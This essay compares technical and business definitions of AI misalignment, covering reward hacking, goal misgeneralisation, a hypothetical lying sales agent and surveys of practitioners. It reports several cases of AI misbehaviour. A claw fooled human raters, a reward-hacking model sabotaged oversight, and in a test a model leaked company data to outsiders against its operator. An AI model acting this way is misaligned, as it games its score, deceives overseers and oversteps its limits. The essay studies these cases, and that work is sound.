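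Their example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, which is what its programmers want. But every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. If the agent has learned the second goal, it will do perfectly in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

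Hubinger and colleagues limited the inner alignment problem to trained models that themselves search for ways to meet a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search, and an image classifier may also work without searching. Ngo and colleagues use a broader term, goal misgeneralisation, for any system that competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions.

| Forrester's category | Forrester's explanation | Closest technical idea |
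|---|---|---|
| **Outer misalignment** | Data scientists use a proxy because no variable perfectly represents the objective | The training objective differs from what the programmers want |
| **Inner misalignment** | Subgoals that a system learns in training diverge from its overall intended goal | The learned goal differs from the training objective |
| **User misalignment** | Bad actors deliberately pull a system away from its goals | Misuse, or an attack on the system |

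The description of the mechanism in Forrester's entry on outer misalignment is almost unchanged from the original. A manager who read only that entry would know that a system can do harm by succeeding on the wrong measure.

The inner category is less clear, because Forrester compares the learned goal with the intended one and leaves out the training objective between them. If an agent perfectly learns a training objective that is a bad proxy for the intended goal, Hubinger and colleagues would call it inner aligned and outer misaligned, so the programmers should change the proxy. The same agent would fit both of Forrester's categories, which gives a manager less help in choosing a remedy. "Subgoals" is also a confusing word for the maze example, because reaching red things was a substitute for reaching doors, not a step towards it.

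"User misalignment" is a new name for deliberate misuse. Companies need to defend their systems against hostile users, and some attacks work because training left a weakness. But the defenses are access controls, filters and security testing, which don't correct a bad proxy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the two subjects separate by covering only accidents.

### Is data the root cause?

Forrester attributes misalignment to machine learning's reliance on data, which often misrepresent the world. It compares AI systems to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows. This explanation fits some of Forrester's examples, such as Google's AI Overviews advising people to put glue on pizza, since that advice may well have come from bad source material.

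Reward hacking can occur even when an agent has accurate information. IBM's *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could hit targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Its information about the boat, the lagoon and the targets was correct, but the designers had rewarded it for earning points when they wanted it to win the race.

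Ngo and colleagues mention a harder case, in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The approvals were mistaken and, in a broad sense, bad data. But the system's own behaviour produced the errors, so nobody could have removed them from a dataset beforehand.

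Forrester's explanation fits the maze example best. The training data were accurate but too uniform, and adding some blue doors would probably have helped. Data are therefore a more plausible root cause of inner misalignment than of outer misalignment, which Forrester itself attributes to the choice of a proxy.

Better data can even make things worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that predicts the results of its actions and then chooses the action whose result it rates most highly. If its ratings are biased, more accurate predictions make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

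### Inevitable misalignment and avoidable catastrophe

Forrester writes that misalignment is inevitable, but that companies can avoid catastrophe if they align by design. A weaker version of the first claim has decent support. Wang and Huang observe that reward hacking has persisted across generations of models, and that new gaming tends to appear after each fix, in places nobody was monitoring. But the loss their theorem predicts may be small, and Skalse and colleagues found safe proxies for limited sets of behaviours, so "inevitable" is too strong for a narrow system.

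For the second half, Forrester offers a method but no evidence of results, such as a comparison between companies that used it and companies that did not. Forrester also doesn't make clear what counts as a catastrophe. It lists harms from discrimination to "catastrophic business failure" and calls them largely avoidable. Yet its earlier post quoted OpenAI's admission that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. The two posts are consistent only if the avoidable catastrophe is a company's ruin, not the loss of human control that worries Ngo.

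Even for ordinary business failures, the method depends on somebody noticing the fault. Forrester advises companies to have a remediation plan from "day zero", which is sensible if misalignment produces a visible failure. Ngo and colleagues warn that a system that understands how people check it may use each penalty to learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Small faults may also spread to other behaviour. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged oversight more than a baseline version did.

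Forrester's advice about people is more useful. It notes that departments have different incentives and optimise for different performance measures, and it advises companies to settle their objectives before asking a system to pursue them. This addresses the source of many bad proxies. But everyone in a company can agree on a bad measure, so someone still has to ask what the system could do to raise that measure.

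### IBM, Hoque and an ERP consultancy

Jonker and Gomstyn define alignment as encoding human values and goals into AI models to make them helpful, safe and reliable. They explain reward hacking correctly and also cover biased hiring tools, political misinformation and a superintelligence that turns the earth into paperclips. Later they use "alignment problem" to mean the growing difficulty of predicting what complex systems will do. Their reward hacking example, the boat in the lagoon, hardly fits this second meaning because it was a simple system with a simple fault.

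The page's larger weakness is that it does not match remedies to risks. It recommends human feedback, artificial training data, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), governance and ethics boards. The list omits changing the reward, the obvious remedy in the boat example. The page ends with links to IBM's governance software and consulting.

*Scopes of Alignment*, by Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM (2025), proposes widening the term further to include competence, meaning the knowledge, skills and behaviours a model needs for its intended purpose. A model that knew too little law to help a law firm would then be misaligned. Jha and colleagues note that if alignment means task reliability, aligning a system just means making it better at carrying out tasks. Forrester's definition is far from Ngo's but quite close to the IBM researchers' technical usage, so business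 writers are not solely responsible for the broadest uses of the term.

The business writer Faisal Hoque makes the change of meaning explicit. In Fast Company's *What happens when your AI doesn't share your values*, he contrasts the usual concern with humanity as a whole with a question for executives: does the AI they buy share their organisation's values, beliefs and priorities? He describes three kinds of "organizational misalignment":

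- **Ethical.** Amazon's recruitment algorithm learned from past hiring to discriminate against women, contrary to the company's stated values.
- **Epistemic.** xAI's chatbot Grok treated a contested claim about "white genocide" in South Africa as fact, a standard of truth that most organisations would reject.
- **Strategic.** A watchdog group claimed that X placed companies' advertisements beside posts praising Nazism, which X disputed. Hoque suggests that an algorithm designed to maximise views might do this because such posts attract attention.

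The strategic case, if it happened that way, is misspecification, because views were a poor proxy for what advertisers wanted. The other two cases have different causes, but this is hard to see from Hoque's heading, which describes how each result looks to the organisation. His standard can also treat a model's moral objection as a fault. He opens with a controlled test in which Claude Opus 4 leaked a company's information to regulators and journalists because it disapproved of the company's conduct. Such a model would be misaligned with a fraudulent company, but it doesn't follow that the public should want it fixed.

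Panorama Consulting advises companies on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs functions such as purchasing, stock and finance. The firm's article *When AI Prioritizes the Wrong Business Outcomes* (Baumann, 2025) attributes "AI misalignment" to vague or outdated business goals. Some of the article's usage of the term is very diluted, since it also covers IT departments that lead a project without the chief executive and companies that automate a broken process.

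But Baumann also writes that "AI optimizes for what you tell it to", which is nearer to the technical idea than Forrester's cave. In one of his examples, companies minimise the cost of holding stock, an incomplete proxy, and then cannot fill their orders. Baumann underestimates how hard the remedy can be. He tells executives to define success precisely, preferably with an independent consultant's help, but executives who know exactly what they want may still be unable to measure it.

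### A sales agent with a bad target

An invented example can test this advice. A software company trains an AI sales agent and rewards it for the value of the contracts it signs, each worth $1,000. The company wants revenue that lasts, but customers can cancel within 90 days for a full refund. The agent can describe the product accurately or promise features the product lacks.

| Agent's behaviour | Contracts signed | Contracts cancelled | Agent's score | Revenue kept |
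|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describes the product accurately** | 100 | 10 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| **Promises missing features** | 150 | 90 | $150,000 | $60,000 |

False promises raise the score by half and cut the revenue the company keeps by a third. The table below lists what a manager would probably do first after reading each account.

| Account | Manager's first action | Effect on the fault |
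|---|---|---|
| **Hubinger and colleagues, outer alignment** | Compare the score with the revenue kept, then change the score | Fixes it |
| **Forrester, outer misalignment** | Look for a proxy closer to the business objective | Fixes it |
| **Forrester, data as the root cause** | Correct and extend the customer records | None, or makes it worse |
| **Forrester, user misalignment** | Look for attackers and tighten access | None |
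| **Jonker and Gomstyn** | Add human feedback and red teaming | Reduces the lies that reviewers catch |
| **Hoque** | Question the vendor, monitor complaints, hold an audit | Reveals it, and fixes it if the audit reaches the score |
| **Baumann** | Have executives define success over a year or more | Fixes it if the new definition becomes the agent's score |

The company can fix the fault by retraining the agent with a reward for revenue that remains after 90 days. Accurate descriptions then score $90,000 and false promises $60,000. Changing the figure on the sales director's dashboard would not be enough, because the agent learns from its own score. The new score is still a proxy, and an agent that also handled cancellations could raise it by making cancellation difficult, so the company should give that job to someone else and keep reading complaints.

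Better customer records could do damage by helping the agent find the people most likely to believe it. If 180 customers then signed and 130 cancelled, the agent's score would rise to $180,000 while the company kept only $50,000. A manager who relied on the 2024 tutorial for managers might also try to fix the agent with better records, since the tutorial treats faulty objectives and faulty data alike.

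The same symptom can have an inner cause, in which case the advice about data is right. Suppose the company had always rewarded lasting revenue, but trained the agent only on large firms, for which the premium plan was always the best choice. The agent might learn to sell the premium plan to everyone. Small firms would buy it, find it too expensive and cancel. The company should then add small firms to the training data, because the score was already correct.

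A manager can tell the two cases apart by checking how the bad sales scored. Sales made with false promises scored high, so the score was at fault. The premium plans that small firms cancelled scored nothing, so the agent was either pursuing something other than its score or bad at its job. If it sold premium plans skilfully and consistently, it was more likely pursuing something else.

### What practitioners say when researchers ask

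*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to asking about alignment directly. In its survey, 111 AI experts rated their familiarity with several concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". A third had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it, while 47 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

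The respondents were specialists, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference. Only 16 per cent (fewer than 20 people) worked in industry, and about 90 per cent of those invited did not reply. Field also invited safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the study, which probably raised the average. Respondents rated their own knowledge without having to define anything, so the survey cannot show what they took "alignment" to mean. Reward hacking was not on the list. The survey does suggest that the term "alignment" had not reached everyone even in the field that uses it most.

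An open question gives better evidence of what practitioners understand. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 developers who build software on existing AI models. The interviewers asked, "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?" The developers consistently answered with concrete faults such as hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour. One mentioned model outputs that broke local laws or caused offence. Another listed jailbreaks, stolen data, racist outputs, and serious bugs in code copied from a model.

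Several of those concerns are security problems or plain errors, so the developers' idea of safety resembles the wide usage in business advice. But when participants brought up indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing people, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures, so the study understates how often developers think about such harms. The follow-up survey of 86 practitioners cannot correct this, because respondents rated specific failures instead of saying what safety meant.

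IBM's public explanation can be compared with what its developers say. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 of them, all from teams building AI agents. The most common concern, raised by 19, was inaccuracy. Eight worried that agents would break their instructions, and one of them said that "the constraints are not really constraints". When ranking risks, the developers gave priority to those that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or clients' needs. Developers who rank risks this way might overlook a bad sales target for some time, because an agent that met the target would be performing well by that measure.

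The questionnaire included a risk called "misaligned actions", defined as actions that conflict with human values, ethics, guidelines or policies. Its examples include using deceptive tactics and applying learned goals wrongly in new situations, which is goal misgeneralisation. Each developer first chose three of eight general principles and saw only the risks under those three. Lee and colleagues had put misaligned actions under "human-centred values", which only two of the 35 developers chose. One of those two ranked the risk. The other 33 developers never saw it, so the result doesn't show that they thought it unimportant.

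The best figures on what managers understand are about responsible AI, a term related to alignment. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about using generative AI responsibly. In the survey, 77 per cent said they or their team had difficulty because it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like. One interviewee called responsible AI a "buzzword" that was "really elusive and vague and abstract".

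That figure needs some caution, because 27 per cent of the same respondents ticked "none" when asked about difficulties. The two shares add up to 104 per cent, so either some people ticked both or one of the numbers is wrong. Uncertainty about responsibility is also different from a mistaken idea of alignment, since a product manager could be unsure what responsible AI requires and still see at once why the sales agent was lying.

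Xing, Nakata and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding AI through the Lens of Organizational Semiotics* that managers may mean something very different by "AI" than algorithm engineers do, and they call the lack of a shared understanding dangerous. They may be right, but they present no data on what either group means.

### Three claims about dilution

Anyone who argues that business scholars left practitioners with a diluted idea of alignment needs separate evidence that the scholars diluted the concept, that practitioners hold a diluted idea of it, and that the first caused the second.

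The advice to practitioners is partly diluted, more in its remedies than in its explanations. All four publishers use "alignment" or "misalignment" for faults with different causes, including bias, misuse and poor management. But each also describes at least one system that succeeds on the wrong measure, so a reader who looks for this mechanism can still find it.

The claim that practitioners hold diluted ideas about alignment is plausible but unproven. Gao and colleagues found that developers interpret "AI safety" broadly, and Smith and colleagues found widespread uncertainty about responsibility. None of these studies asked practitioners to explain reward hacking or to choose a remedy for it.

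None of these studies tests whether academic translation caused this, and the sources that the advice cites give some reason to doubt it. Forrester quotes Ngo, Jonker and Gomstyn cite AI research papers and OpenAI, and Baumann cites nobody. Only Hoque draws on business school research, which Sverre Spoelstra of Lund University and Copenhagen Business School did with Hoque's colleague Paul Scade. Much of the advice seems to have come from AI research without passing through IS or management journals, although writers do not cite everything that influences them.

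The wider literature is poorly suited to settling the question. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work with AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, but only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews can show what people believe, but seldom which of the things they have read led them to believe it.

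An experiment could test how what managers read about alignment affects what they understand. Researchers might randomly assign 400 managers to read a technical account of reward hacking, an information systems article on alignment, a consultant's post or something unrelated. The managers would then examine four faulty systems, explain the cause of each fault in their own words and choose a remedy. One system would have a bad target, one would have outdated data, one would be under attack and one would have made a simple mistake.

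The choice of remedy matters most. A manager who picks the right remedy for each of the four systems understands how their problems differ, even if he or she calls them all "misaligned". Recommending better data every time would show that the manager no longer distinguishes between them. With 100 people in each group, the researchers would have slightly more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct remedies from 50 to 70 per cent. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

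If readers of the IS article did worse than those who read something unrelated, that would show that academic translation can cause confusion. To learn whether it has done so in the past, researchers would also need to find out what managers had already read and whether the definitions in consultants' advice appeared in academic articles first.
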